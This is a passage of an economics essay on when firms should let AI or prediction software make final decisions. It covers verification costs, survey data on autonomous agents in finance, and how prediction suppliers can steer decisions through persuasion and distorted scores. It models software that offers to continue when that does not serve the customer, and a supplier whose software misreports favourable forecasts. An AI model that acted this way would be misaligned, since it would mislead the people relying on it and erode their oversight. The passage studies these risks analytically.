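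The last row illustrates antagonistic AI, which recommends a candidate worth 0.8 to the firm, the same as the manager's favourite, but worth only a tenth as much as that favourite to the manager. The manager works harder to avoid this candidate, and the firm earns more than it would with an AI that recommended the best person for the job. The firm would lose from using antagonistic AI if the manager were already working hard enough, or if the disliked candidate were much worse for the firm.

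In the remaining type, unreliable AI, the AI has the final say, but the firm deliberately makes it less capable than it could be to keep the manager alert. This never happens with the cost function used here. The firm's payoff first falls and then rises with E, so a firm should use either no AI or the best available. A mediocre AI can be the best choice only if the manager's effort falls little at first as the AI improves and then drops sharply.

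In an interview with Miller (2020), Athey used hiring to illustrate a problem that antagonistic AI could cause. Suppose managers prefer people who look like them, and the firm trains an AI without that bias. If the managers still have the final say, they may read every application carefully in order to argue for the people they prefer. The firm then gets their effort but not the fairer hiring it wanted. If it lets the AI overrule them, decisions are fairer but the managers put in less effort.

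A bonus for good hires might motivate the manager without the firm having to make the AI worse. The paper leaves out performance pay to isolate the effect of authority, so it probably overstates how often a firm should make its AI worse on purpose. The firm must also know how good the AI is, what the manager wants and how the manager's effort responds to incentives.

### When the worker chooses whether to check

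The firm in this model chooses who makes the final decision, and its choice is binding. In many offices, though, a worker can hand a task to AI without telling anyone. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses whether to use the AI and how carefully to check its output. If the worker finds an error, they redo the task themselves.

In the main numerical example, a worker gets a task right 75 percent of the time and the AI 65 percent. Success gives the worker a gain of 8 and the firm 14, while failure gives the worker a loss of 6 and the firm 12. Suppose the effort of doing the task subtracts 1.5 from the worker's payoff, of which the firm bears 30 percent, while using the AI subtracts nothing.

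| What the worker does | Worker's payoff | Firm's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Does the task | 3.0 | 7.05 |
| Uses AI without checking | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Uses AI and checks well | 4.2 | 8.7 |

In the second row, a worker who has no skill at checking uses the AI and passes on whatever it produces. The worker gains 0.1, and the firm loses more than 2. The worker knows exactly how often the AI fails but uses it anyway because the firm bears most of the loss from its errors. In the third row, the worker is good at checking and catches about 60 percent of the AI's errors, and both sides do better than they would without AI.

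A slightly better AI can again leave the firm worse off. For example, another worker has no checking skill, and the task costs this worker 1.25. When the AI is right 65 percent of the time, the worker does the task personally, and the firm gets about 7.1. If the AI improves to 67 percent, the worker starts using it, and the firm gets 5.4. The change is sudden because the worker always does best by delegating either everything or nothing. Huang and colleagues also find that a modest improvement in checking skill can do harm if it leads someone to start using AI before they can check it well enough.

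Pay can solve part of the problem. In the first example, a bonus of just over 1 for each success would make the worker do the task again. The firm would be left with about 6.3, less than it had before AI but more than the 4.9 it gets from unchecked work. If the firm can observe checking, it could also reward that directly.

Huang and colleagues show how real records could supply the model's numbers, using data from one clinician who read chest X-rays. The clinician alone matched a panel of experts on all 14 possible findings in 17 of 38 cases. The AI alone matched the panel in 14 cases, and the clinician with the AI's help matched it in 15 while taking about a third less time. That fits the pattern of a worker who saves effort and loses some accuracy, although a difference of two cases could easily be chance.

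This model suggests that the worker's ability to check the AI matters more than who has the formal right to decide. If a firm leaves the final decision to people who can't check the AI or have no reason to, they may not pay attention, and the AI will decide in practice. The firm would then pay for the human without getting the extra effort that the manager provides in Athey and colleagues' model.

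### When checking costs too much

Some decisions are hard for anyone to check, because their results take years to appear. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, compare the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) In the simplest version of their model,

cost to automate = difficulty of the task / computing power

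cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the outcome is known / expert's experience.

A firm automates a task if automation costs less than a human's wage. It can afford to check the result if checking costs less than the most it is willing to pay for safety. Each condition can hold or fail, so together they create four zones.

| | Affordable to verify | Too costly to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
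| **Costly to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

A programmer learns almost at once whether code runs, but an investor may wait years to learn whether a start-up was worth backing. Catalini and colleagues treat this wait as a cost even if checking takes little time, because someone remains responsible for any undiscovered error. They suggest that chatbots, image generators and short code snippets spread first because people could check the output in seconds.

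A firm may still gain from automating in the runaway risk zone, because other people bear much of the harm. Suppose automating a decision saves a lender 10, and errors cause an average of 15 in harm, of which the lender bears 4. Checking would prevent the harm but costs 8. The lender earns 6 without checks and 2 with them, so it doesn't check. For everyone combined, unchecked automation is worth −5 and checked automation is worth 2. If the law made the lender pay for all the harm, checking would become its best choice. In the model, liability works by raising the amount a firm is willing to spend on verification.

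Verification may also become more expensive, because automation takes away the routine work that gives juniors experience. If experience halves and wages stay the same, the cost of verification doubles. Firms could offset this with simulated practice, or with tools that reveal errors sooner. Using AI to check AI is cheaper, but Catalini and colleagues warn that it creates false confidence when the systems share blind spots. Kohli's AI judges shared errors, which gives that warning some support.

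Catalini and colleagues argue in part against Agrawal and colleagues, whose models treat human judgment as the main limit on the value of AI. They argue that AI systems that plan and act for themselves increasingly supply this judgment, and that trust becomes scarce instead. Their model overstates the case by counting only verified work as productive. An AI system that chose the firm's favourite candidate three times in four would be valuable to the firm in Athey and colleagues' model even if no one checked its choices. Lack of verification matters most where mistakes are costly and hard to reverse.

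In the model, whether a firm gains from letting AI make the final decision also depends on how soon and how cheaply the firm will discover a mistake. A firm may therefore have reason to give more authority to an AI system that approves card payments than to one with the same success rate that approves 30-year loans, because it would usually discover a bad payment sooner.

### When the seller limits what AI can do

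Firms usually buy AI systems, so the seller partly determines how much they can let the AI decide. In Caro-Burnett's *Delegation and Oversight* (2026), a seller offers products that differ in price, in how much work the AI may do by itself, and in the tools for guiding and overseeing it. The customer chooses a product and then decides how much to delegate, up to that product's limit.

Doing the work personally is worth 1 to the customer, and delegating it is worth x minus the AI's expected error. A customer who knew the expected error would delegate only if it was below x − 1. But the AI offers to continue whenever its expected error is below x, because its payoff doesn't include what the customer could have achieved alone. If x is 2 and the expected error is 1.5, the AI offers to continue even though delegating is worth 0.5 to the customer, less than the 1 from doing the work personally.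 The customer can't observe the AI's reliability on this task, so they have to decide based on its average reliability across all the cases in which it would offer to continue.

The seller may limit the AI's autonomy purely to charge more. In a simplified case with three customers and no errors, full autonomy is worth 1 to one customer and 0.5 to each of the other two, and half as much autonomy is worth half as much to each. Full autonomy costs the seller 0.25 per customer to supply, and half costs 0.0625. If the seller offers everyone full autonomy at a price of 0.5, it earns a profit of 0.75. If it sells a full version at 0.75 and a restricted one at 0.25, it earns 0.875, because the keenest customer will then pay more for the full version. If the seller could tell the customers apart and charge each a different price, it would give all three full autonomy.

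In Caro-Burnett's model, sellers combine more autonomy with better oversight tools, because customers who delegate more also gain more from accurate work. The correlation between autonomy and oversight was 0.55 in a set of 35 AI products and installations, and 0.90 among the 14 general-purpose commercial ones. Caro-Burnett selected these examples and scored them with help from ChatGPT, so they illustrate the pattern but do not test the model. The model implies that a firm's AI may have to ask for permission because the firm bought the cheaper version, and not necessarily because of safety or the firm's own preferences.

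### How often firms let AI act alone

Surveys show that most financial firms still keep AI systems within limits. In October 2026, the UK's central bank and its Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published their fourth survey on the subject, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Of the 105 firms that answered it in full, 80 percent had deployed AI agents, which in this context means systems that can take actions such as sending messages or changing files. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) breaks down how they used them:

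| Use of AI agents | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Supporting people's decisions | 80% |
| Acting within predefined rules | 46% |
| Acting alone, with human approval for some actions | 22% |
| Starting and completing actions with little human involvement | 2% |

Two percent of 105 firms is about two firms. No more than 9 percent were using agents, or expected to within the next year, for sensitive actions such as making trades, starting payments or approving outcomes for customers. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide on trades, according to a Financial Times report summarised in 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026).

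Other figures suggest that firms are less cautious. According to CIO Dive, a June 2026 report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit group, found that 93 percent of financial firms with AI agents gave them autonomy. The difference probably depends largely on what counts as autonomy. An agent that refunds any disputed charge under £20 acts without approval, but someone has already decided what it should do. Nearly half of the firms in the British survey use agents of this kind, whose rules resemble the coded judgments in Agrawal and colleagues' model.

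The trend is also hard to measure. The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk* reports that 2 percent of AI uses in the 2024 edition of the British survey involved fully autonomous decisions. The 2026 figure is also 2 percent, but the two aren't directly comparable because the earlier survey counted uses of any kind of AI, while the later figure counts firms with a certain kind of agent.

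Records of what AI systems do give more detail, although mainly about programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed about a million actions that the company's model Claude took through other firms' software. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 percent of them, and 0.8 percent appeared to be irreversible. Claude itself classified the actions, and Anthropic couldn't see whether anyone reviewed the results later.

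New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, let it run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while people who had used it 750 times did so in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newer users. They had replaced approval in advance with supervision, which Athey and colleagues' model doesn't include. In that model, one side has the final say and the other can only make suggestions, whereas a programmer who watches Claude work lets it decide by default but can step in at any time.

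Humans were involved in 67 percent of actions on complex tasks, compared with 87 percent on the simplest. If firms delegated only what they could easily check, one would expect more human involvement in complex tasks, not less. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as tasks get longer, and that experienced users may bring more of the complex tasks.

In some cases, the customer states little more than a goal. In Anthropic's data, a group of actions that involved trading cryptocurrency for profit scored 7.7 out of 10 for autonomy, among the highest of any group, although Anthropic couldn't tell whether any of the trades were real. An instruction to make a profit leaves much of the objective unspecified. Suppose one trade is certain to earn 5, and another is equally likely to earn 30 or lose 15. The second earns more on average, at 7.5, but a customer who can't afford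 to lose 15 would want the first. Unless the customer says how much risk to take, the software has to choose.

### Speed, cost and rivals

There is much better evidence on what firms delegate to AI than on why they delegate it. Anthropic's Economic Index report of September 2025 found that 77 percent of businesses' uses of Claude through its programming interface were automation, compared with about half of uses in its chat application. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, said in Claims Journal's *Anthropic* (2025) that it was unclear whether automation had increased because the models were more capable or because people were more willing to delegate.

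Speed is one likely reason for a firm to let AI make the final decision. techUK's *Agents of Change* (2026), a report by a British industry group, describes AI agents that detect fraud during live calls to contact centres, where a decision that comes after the call may be useless. In Athey and colleagues' model, a choice is worth the same however long it takes, but adding even a small loss from delay can change who should decide. In the example with b = 0.8 and E = 0.5, the manager should have the final say over an AI that recommends the firm's favourite if delay doesn't matter. If waiting for the manager reduces a decision's value by more than about 4 percent, the firm does better to let the AI decide and consult the manager only when the AI finds nothing.

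The same model also leaves out the cost of employing the manager, who stays in the job under either arrangement. With b = 0.8 and an AI that succeeds 90 percent of the time, the firm earns 0.9 from the AI alone and 0.906 with the manager's help. Almost any salary would exceed that gain of 0.006. Huang and colleagues and Catalini and colleagues do count the cost of labour, but the firm in Huang and colleagues' model still cannot dismiss the worker and run the AI alone.

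Competition can also lead a firm to let AI make the final decision. Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) describes banks hurrying to introduce AI agents. None of the four models includes two firms competing for the same customers, although Catalini and colleagues argue that competitive pressure encourages firms to deploy AI without checks. Suppose two banks each earn 10. A bank that lets AI approve loans instantly takes 3 in earnings from its rival but loses 2 through extra mistakes. If only one bank does this, it earns 11 and its rival earns 7. If both do, neither gains business from the other, and each earns 8. Each bank earns more by delegating, whether or not the other does, even though both would earn more if neither did.

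The FCA, however, told Reuters that it would hold senior managers responsible for wrongdoing that involves AI agents. That should make banks more willing to pay for checks, as Catalini and colleagues' model predicts, but the banks also need to be able to carry them out. According to 凤凰网, only 24 percent of the firms in the British survey said they had a deep understanding of the AI systems they bought from outside suppliers, and 81 percent relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances.

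## How supplying predictions can give a machine control over decisions

Fraud software can also come to control decisions that a bank never chose to hand over. Economists have modelled two ways this can happen. The bank's employees may have too many alerts to examine, or whoever designs the alerts may steer the employees by choosing what information they receive.

### Why people approve what they could overrule

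Aghion and Tirole (1997) explain in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* why a boss who hasn't studied the options approves the project that a subordinate proposes, provided their interests aren't too different. Choosing another project blindly could turn out much worse. They see this throughout large companies, where shareholders have limited control over the board and top executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose.

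Bosses check less when they supervise more people or have less time. For example, a boss may approve a product that will soon be obsolete with little or no checking, because the company loses sales each week the check takes. An employee who receives a fraud alert during a customer's call has similarly little time to check it.

A boss's inattention has a benefit when the subordinate is a person. Suppose the boss values their own favourite project at 1 and the subordinate's favourite at 0.8, and the subordinate responds to interference as the hiring manager did in Athey and colleagues' model. If the boss studies 60 percent of decisions, the subordinate finds a project only 40 percent of the time, and the boss gets 0.728 on average. If the boss studies only 20 percent, the subordinate finds a project 80 percent of the time, and the boss still gets 0.712. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a firm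 does best when its bosses are somewhat overloaded, because overload makes their promise not to interfere believable.

Software doesn't work harder when people check it less often. If it found a project 40 percent of the time however often the boss checked, a boss who cut their checks from 60 to 20 percent of decisions would reduce their own payoff from 0.728 to 0.456. Leaving decisions to software therefore needs a justification other than greater effort.

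### Watching fewer decisions to judge them better

In *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Agrawal and colleagues assume that the more kinds of decision a person watches, the worse the person becomes at spotting hidden costs in any of them. When the person doesn't watch a kind of decision, the prediction alone determines it, so the software has real authority over it.

Suppose the café owner now runs a chain and must decide whether to open a branch, change a menu or extend opening hours. As before, for each decision the risky action pays 10 in the good state and 0 in the bad one, and the safe action pays 6. The software identifies the state 80 percent of the time (e = 0.8). A hidden cost is present 40 percent of the time (ρ = 0.8) and reduces the good payoff by 12 for a branch, 8 for a menu and 5 for opening hours. For simplicity, the owner never spots hidden opportunities.

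If c is the chance of spotting a hidden cost of size Δ, watching one kind of decision adds

(eρ/4) × c × (S + Δ − R) = 0.16c(Δ − 4)

to its average payoff. The 0.16 is the chance that the software gives a favourable forecast (0.4) multiplied by the chance that there is a hidden cost (0.4). The last term is what the owner saves by switching to the safe action: 8 for a branch, 4 for a menu and 1 for opening hours.

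| Kinds of decision watched | Chance of spotting a hidden cost | Gain on branches | Gain on menus | Gain on hours | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branches only | 0.90 | 1.152 | 0 | 0 | 1.152 |
| Branches and menus | 0.50 | 0.640 | 0.320 | 0 | 0.960 |
| All three | 0.35 | 0.448 | 0.224 | 0.056 | 0.728 |

The owner does best to watch only the branches and let the software settle the other two, even though the software wouldn't decide about menus better than the owner. Watching menus too would add 0.576 if it didn't distract the owner from branches. But it reduces the gain on branches by 0.512 and, because the divided owner is less likely to spot anything, adds only 0.320.

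Agrawal and colleagues prove that, in general, the person watches every kind of decision whose hidden effects are larger than a cutoff and leaves the rest to the software. Even just below the cutoff, the person could improve on the software's decisions. The main example in their slides on the model is radiology, where the safe action is an invasive procedure and the risky one is to wait for more symptoms. On this account, a radiologist with too many kinds of scan to watch would let the software decide for the kinds where waiting by mistake does the least harm.

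### When software settles more decisions

Better prediction can raise the cutoff. Suppose the owner also has a 50 percent chance of spotting a hidden opportunity, however many kinds of decision they watch, and that hidden opportunities are as large and as common as hidden costs.

| Kinds of decision watched | Total gain if software identifies the state 40% of the time | Total gain if it does so 80% of the time |
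|---|---|---|
| Branches only | 1.176 | 1.352 |
| Branches and menus | 1.440 | 1.280 |
| All three | 1.504 | 1.108 |

In this model, the owner needs to concentrate to spot hidden costs but not hidden opportunities. With the weaker software, most of the gain comes from hidden opportunities, so the owner should watch everything. With the stronger software, more of the gain comes from hidden costs, so the owner should watch only the branches.

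Agrawal and colleagues' fourth proposition states that better prediction raises the cutoff if

c(S + d − R) ≤ o(R + d + r − 2S),

where d is the size of the hidden effect at the cutoff and o is the chance of spotting an opportunity. In words, better prediction must not increase what the person would add by watching the marginal kind of decision. They point out that this condition is sufficient but not necessary. In fact, under their assumptions, better prediction can never lower the cutoff. Watching one more kind of decision always helps with opportunities, so the only reason to leave it out is to concentrate on hidden costs, and that reason gets stronger as predictions become more common. If the person never spots opportunities, as in the first table, better prediction scales up every gain equally and the cutoff stays put.

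The result could reverse if divided attention impaired the search for opportunities more than the search for costs. People would then concentrate their attention when predictions were scarce and spread it as predictions improved. The paper has no evidence on which kind of judgment divided attention impairs more.

The fifth proposition, which is more surprising, is that software also gains authority when consequential cases become more common. With the weaker software, the owner should watch all three kinds of decision. But if the chain starts to expand and there are three times as many decisions about branches, the best choice is to watch only those, for a gain of 3.53 against 3.15 for watching everything. Distraction does more damage because there are more branch decisions to get wrong. Agrawal and colleagues contrast this with a 2016 paper by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo,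 and conclude that a more complex world may widen the range of decisions that machines control. But the owner also intervenes more often in the decisions they still watch, so the total amount of human judgment could rise or fall.

The model measures the owner's load by the number of kinds of decision, not the number of cases. It therefore assumes that an owner with three times as many branches to consider judges each one as well as before, which is hard to believe. A real owner might have to leave some of the branches to the software too.

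### Choosing what the decision-maker learns

An attentive person can still lose some control if someone else decides what they find out. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor and a judge who both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The judge wants to be right and convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50 percent. The prosecutor always wants a conviction and chooses what to investigate, such as which forensic tests to order, but has to report the results honestly.

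With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. With an investigation that always reveals the truth, the judge convicts 30 percent. The prosecutor does best with one that always incriminates the guilty and also incriminates three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants:

| | Guilty | Innocent | Judge's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence incriminates | 30 | 30 | Convict |
| Evidence clears | 0 | 40 | Acquit |

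Half of the incriminated defendants are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. The judge therefore convicts all of them, or 60 percent of all defendants, while knowing that 70 percent of all defendants are innocent. The judge knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation and why. Nobody has lied, and the judge has made no error of reasoning, but the judge is right 70 percent of the time, no more often than if they had acquitted everyone without looking at the evidence.

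The only constraint on the prosecutor is that the judge's beliefs after seeing the evidence must average out to the belief before it. Here, 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If p is the initial probability of guilt and t is the decision threshold, with p below t, the prosecutor can get a conviction in at most p/t of cases. If the judge convicted only when at least 90 percent sure of guilt, the prosecutor could get a conviction in at most one case in three. The judge's payoffs set the threshold, so judgment in the economists' sense still limits what the supplier of information can do.

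A low threshold gives the supplier much more room to influence decisions. In the card example, the bank refuses any payment with more than a 10.7 percent chance of fraud. Suppose 1 percent of payments are fraudulent, and the supplier earns a fee for every payment the bank refuses. It can design an alert that makes the bank refuse 0.01/0.107, or about 9.3 percent, of payments. Out of 10,000 payments, the alert flags all 100 frauds and about 833 good payments. The bank earns 9,800, the same as if it approved every payment without the software, so it gets none of the benefit of the prediction. An alert that flagged only the frauds would have earned it 19,800.

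Kamenica and Gentzkow find that this kind of persuasion generally works when there is something the sender would want the other person to know, and when a small change in that person's beliefs wouldn't change their decision. A choice between approving and refusing usually meets the second condition. Their main assumption is that the sender fixes the rule in advance and can't hide or alter the results. The law can enforce this, as when the US Supreme Court required prosecutors to disclose evidence that favours the accused. Software that applies a fixed rule to every payment may also come close to meeting this assumption. Publishing the rule doesn't protect the bank, because the bank already knows the rule in the model.

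The supplier needs to know the bank's initial belief. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers a prosecutor who knows only that the court has convicted 40 percent of past defendants. If the judge's threshold for convicting is a 50 percent probability of guilt, that record is consistent with anything from 20 to 70 percent of defendants being guilty, so a supplier may learn little from past decisions alone about how much it can influence future ones.

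### Scores adjusted to the person who reads them

In *Decision-aid or Controller?*, Xu and Dean (2023) consider a supplier that can change its scores freely. They begin with a person who responds to scores in a fixed way. For example, a loan manager treats an 80 percent chance of repayment as if it were 67 percent and so lends too cautiously. If the software reports 94 percent instead, the manager acts as if the chance were 80 percent, as the lender wanted. Similarly, a judge who is more lenient towards women gets a score of 0.27 for a woman and 0.64 for a man, and makes the same decision, 0.4, for both.

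Choosing the scores gives the designer full control if, for every decision the designer wants, some score would lead the person to make it. No score would work on a judge who would never release a murder defendant. The designer can often learn how a person responds to scores from past decisions, even if all the past scores were honest. In Xu and Dean's main example, this requires cases that looked the same to the person but had different scores, and enough variety in what the person saw.

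The method stops working once the person realises what is happening. Suppose a loan officer wants to treat applicants from a favoured group as if their odds of repaying were double. For an applicant with an even chance of repaying, the lender has the software report 33 percent, so that doubling the odds brings them back to even. Once the officer works this out, they multiply the odds by four instead. The lender lowers the score to 20 percent, the officer multiplies by eight, and the lender lowers it to 11 percent. Eventually, nearly every applicant gets a score close to zero, and the officer can learn almost nothing from the scores.

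Xu and Dean show that if the lender and the officer both anticipate this, the software can convey only a rough range. Suppose repayment chances are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, and the officer wants to treat everyone as 10 points better than they are. The most informative score the officer can trust has two values, "below 70" and "above 70". With any finer scale, the lender would be tempted to understate the scores. The lender no longer controls the officer's decisions, but both lose information they could have used.

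Xu and Dean assume that the software can already determine the ideal decision and that the person has no information that the software lacks. Under these assumptions, it is hard to see why the lender would keep the officer, except for reasons such as accountability.

### When a less accurate score leads to better decisions

Xu (2024), in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, assumes that the person has useful knowledge of their own. Xu's example is the child protection service in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where software scores reports of maltreatment. The service automatically accepts cases above certain scores, and a social worker decides the rest. The social worker may have information the software lacks, but may investigate too rarely because investigating is hard work.

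In a hypothetical example, 30 percent of reports are serious. The agency loses 7 units if it misses a serious report and 3 units if it investigates needlessly, so it wants an investigation whenever the risk is above 30 percent. The social worker investigates only when the risk is at least 50 percent. The social worker's own information about a case is right 80 percent of the time.

| Score | Risk if the score is low | Risk if the score is high | Agency's average loss |
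|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.84 |
| Most accurate available | 15% | 70% | 1.01 |
| Deliberately blurred | 20% | 70% | 0.79 |

The most accurate score is worse than having no software. When that score is low, even alarming information from a home visit raises the social worker's estimate only to 41 percent, so they don't investigate, although the agency would have wanted them to. The blurred score gives a low rating to a few families who would otherwise have had a high one. Alarming information after a low score then raises the social worker's estimate to 50 percent, just enough for them to investigate. With either score, the agency acts by itself when the rating is high.

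The prosecutor used the same technique, but here it serves the organisation responsible for the decision. Xu also finds that leaving a decision to the person helps only if their information could lead them to either action and the agency, knowing what they know, would agree in both cases. Extra information can therefore do harm. When the score is 60 percent, a social worker with no information of their own investigates, as the agency wants. If they have reassuring information from a source that is right 65 percent of the time, their estimate drops to 45 percent and they wrongly let the case go.

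Xu concludes that rules requiring a human to make the decision, or requiring predictions to be as accurate as possible, can make some decisions worse. Xu cites the European Union's AI Act, which requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems, and interprets this as requiring a person to make every decision. That is stricter than the quoted wording, since a person can oversee automatic decisions without making each one. An agency that blurs the scores it gives social workers also has to know how their priorities differ from its own, and social workers who found out about the blurring might stop trusting any of the scores.

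### Influence without formal authority

People may also follow software because they think it is right. Gans (2025), in *AI as Strategist*, models an AI system that recommends a choice to a manager who is free to ignore it. If the manager follows it a share f of the time, the chance that the decision is right is

f × (AI's accuracy) + (1 − f) × (manager's accuracy).

In one of Gans's examples, a manufacturer is reorganising its supply chain. The AI is right 90 percent of the time and the manager 80 percent, and the manager follows the AI 85 percent of the time. The decision is right 88.5 percent of the time, so giving the AI formal authority would add only 1.5 percentage points. For a decision about entering a new market, the AI is right 70 percent of the time and the manager 60 percent, but the manager follows the AI only 40 percent of the time. Formal authority would raise the share of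 correct decisions by 6 percentage points, from 64 to 70 percent.

Software may therefore have the least formal authority where it has the most control in practice. In *AI as strategist*, an article for Rotman Management magazine, Gans describes store managers who readily adopt an AI system's stocking plans because they can see that its forecasts work. In a revised abstract for the paper, Gans adds that an AI system needs less authority if people can follow its reasoning.

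Gans's formula gives a larger benefit from formal authority because it uses the manager's accuracy even when the manager follows the AI. The percentages above use the AI's accuracy in that case, which makes more sense and matches an earlier equation in the same paper. This correction strengthens the main argument, because formal authority then adds nothing to accuracy once the manager always follows the AI.

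Managers may even follow advice they think is wrong. Suppose a manager is 80 percent sure of a plan that is worth 10 if it is right. If the other departments have already built their plans around the software's forecast, and matching them is worth 9, the manager does better by following the forecast. One AI system can also explain its reasoning to every manager at once, which no chief executive has time to do.

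The paper is a thought experiment about AI more capable than the systems that existed when it was written. Gans assumes that AI is most persuasive where data are plentiful and least persuasive where decisions depend on judgment. He admits that in a sense this contrast "lacks foundation".

### When giving up control pays

If whoever supplies a prediction already controls part of the decision, the division between machines that predict and people who judge may look naive. This criticism is unfair to Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb on attention, because they modelled that problem in 2018, but it has more force on persuasion. Their 2018 models don't include a supplier with its own aims, and when they consider how to design a prediction, they choose the design that is best for its user. The prosecutor's method requires a designer who wants something different from what the user wants, such as a supplier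 with a fee to earn or an employer who distrusts its staff.

Giving up control through inattention is efficient when the decisions people stop watching matter less than the ones they still watch, and more staff would cost more than they add. In the café chain, a second person who watched only menus would add 0.576 for each round of decisions, and a third who watched only opening hours would add 0.144. If each person's wages would be more than that person adds, the software should decide both menus and opening hours.

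But the owner has to know where the large hidden costs are, and may not discover new ones without watching for them. Suppose a new rule on noise at night raises the hidden cost of longer opening hours from 5 to 20. Watching opening hours alone would now gain 2.3, twice as much as watching branches, but an owner who stopped watching opening hours a year ago may not know this. An employee who bears only part of the cost of mistakes has a further reason to watch too little.

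Inattention is most dangerous when the supplier has its own aims. Persuasion can't leave the judge or the bank worse off than they would be with no information, because both work out whether each report justifies acting on it. The café owner doesn't check reports about menus this way. With honest software, each menu decision is worth 7.6 on average. If the supplier earns a commission on new menus and always reports that conditions are good, the owner changes the menu every time and gets 5, which is less than the 6 the owner would have got by taking the safe option without any software.

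The owner could catch this supplier by counting the favourable forecasts, without examining any menus, because an honest supplier's software would give one for about 40 percent of menu decisions. The same check wouldn't catch the bank's supplier, whose alerts are accurate but omit the underlying probabilities. The bank could refuse to act on any alert unless at least half of the flagged payments are fraudulent. The supplier would then flag at most 200 payments in 10,000, and the bank would earn 18,600 instead of 9,800. This works only if the bank can commit to ignoring less precise alerts, even when acting on one would be profitable. Alternatively, the bank could insist on seeing the probabilities and apply its own threshold, although somebody would still have chosen what the software predicts.

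## Value choices inside a prediction, and who makes them

Before anyone at a bank sees a fraud score, a developer has decided what counts as fraud by choosing the target variable, the measured quantity the software learns to predict. If the target is payments customers reported, a theft nobody noticed counts as a legitimate payment. If the target is payments the bank had to refund, a theft for which the shop bore the loss also counts as legitimate. A bank that cares only about its own losses might prefer the second target, but the shops would not.

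### Errors and cut-offs

The developer also chooses how heavily to penalise each kind of error in training. Suppose a missed fraud counts ten times as much as a false alarm. With common training methods, a payment whose true chance of fraud is p then gets a score of

10p / (10p + 1 − p).

A payment with a 5 percent chance of fraud scores 34 percent. The bank in the card example should approve it, because 5 percent is below its threshold of 10.7 percent, but it would refuse the payment if it mistook the score for a probability. Only someone who knew about the weighting could work out that the right threshold on this scale is 54.5 percent.

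When software predicts an amount, how its errors are penalised can change who ranks first. Suppose every patient in one group will cost $3,000 next year, while in a second group nine in ten will cost $1,000 and the tenth will cost $51,000. Software that minimises squared error predicts the average, which is $6,000 for the second group, so it ranks that group higher. Software that minimises absolute error predicts the median, which is $1,000 for the second group, so it ranks the first group higher. A developer who picks one of these measures for technical reasons is also deciding whether a small chance of catastrophe matters more than a steady need.

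A cut-off for alerts also implies a ratio of costs. Alerting above a probability t makes sense if a false alarm costs t/(1 − t) times as much as a missed fraud, so a default cut-off of 50 percent treats the two errors as equally bad. For the bank, a missed fraud costs 100 and a false alarm 12. If it kept the default, it would approve a payment with a 30 percent chance of fraud and lose 21.6 more on average than if it had refused.

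Even a bank that insists on plain probabilities and sets its own cut-off cannot turn a forecast of reported thefts into a forecast of unnoticed ones.

### A university that wants more than grades

The university in Prat's comment can forecast an applicant's grades, but it wants inspiring, successful and ethical graduates who will add to its reputation and finances. Grades are probably connected with these qualities, but nobody knows how strongly. The strength of that connection limits how much the university can gain from predicting grades more accurately.

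Suppose the university admits the top tenth of applicants by predicted grades. If everything follows a bell curve, and the forecast is related to a graduate's long-run value only through grades, the admitted students will exceed the average applicant in long-run value by about

1.75 × r × ρ

standard deviations. Here r is the correlation between predicted and actual grades, and ρ is the correlation between grades and long-run value. With ρ = 0.3, improving the forecast from r = 0.5 to r = 0.9 raises the gain from 0.26 to 0.47. A different target with ρ = 0.6 would give a gain of 0.53 even if the university could forecast it no better than r = 0.5.

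The same gap affects how the university should reward its head of admissions. It could reward good grades, which are easy to check and give a strong incentive, or academic reputation, which is closer to what it wants but hard to attribute to anyone. Prat suggests that as AI gets cheaper, organisations should move towards rewarding judgment, even though it is harder to measure.

### Predicting cost instead of need

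The best-documented case of a badly chosen target comes from American health care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined software that selects patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind assess about 200 million people in the United States each year. At the hospital they studied, patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically. For patients between the 55th and 97th percentiles, their own doctor considered whether to enrol them.

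The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. The software did not use race as an input. Its developers had trained it to predict medical costs in the following year, and its forecasts were about equally accurate for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to have medical costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995.

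Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had fewer operations and specialist visits, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients. Because of this gap, even software that predicted costs perfectly would underestimate how ill Black patients were.

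Cost was a defensible choice because one aim of the programmes is to save money, insurers already hold the data, and a Society of Actuaries review of ten widely used algorithms also judged them by how well they predicted cost. To find out how much the choice mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models on the same hospital's data in the same way, changing only the target. The table describes the 3 percent of patients that each model ranked highest.

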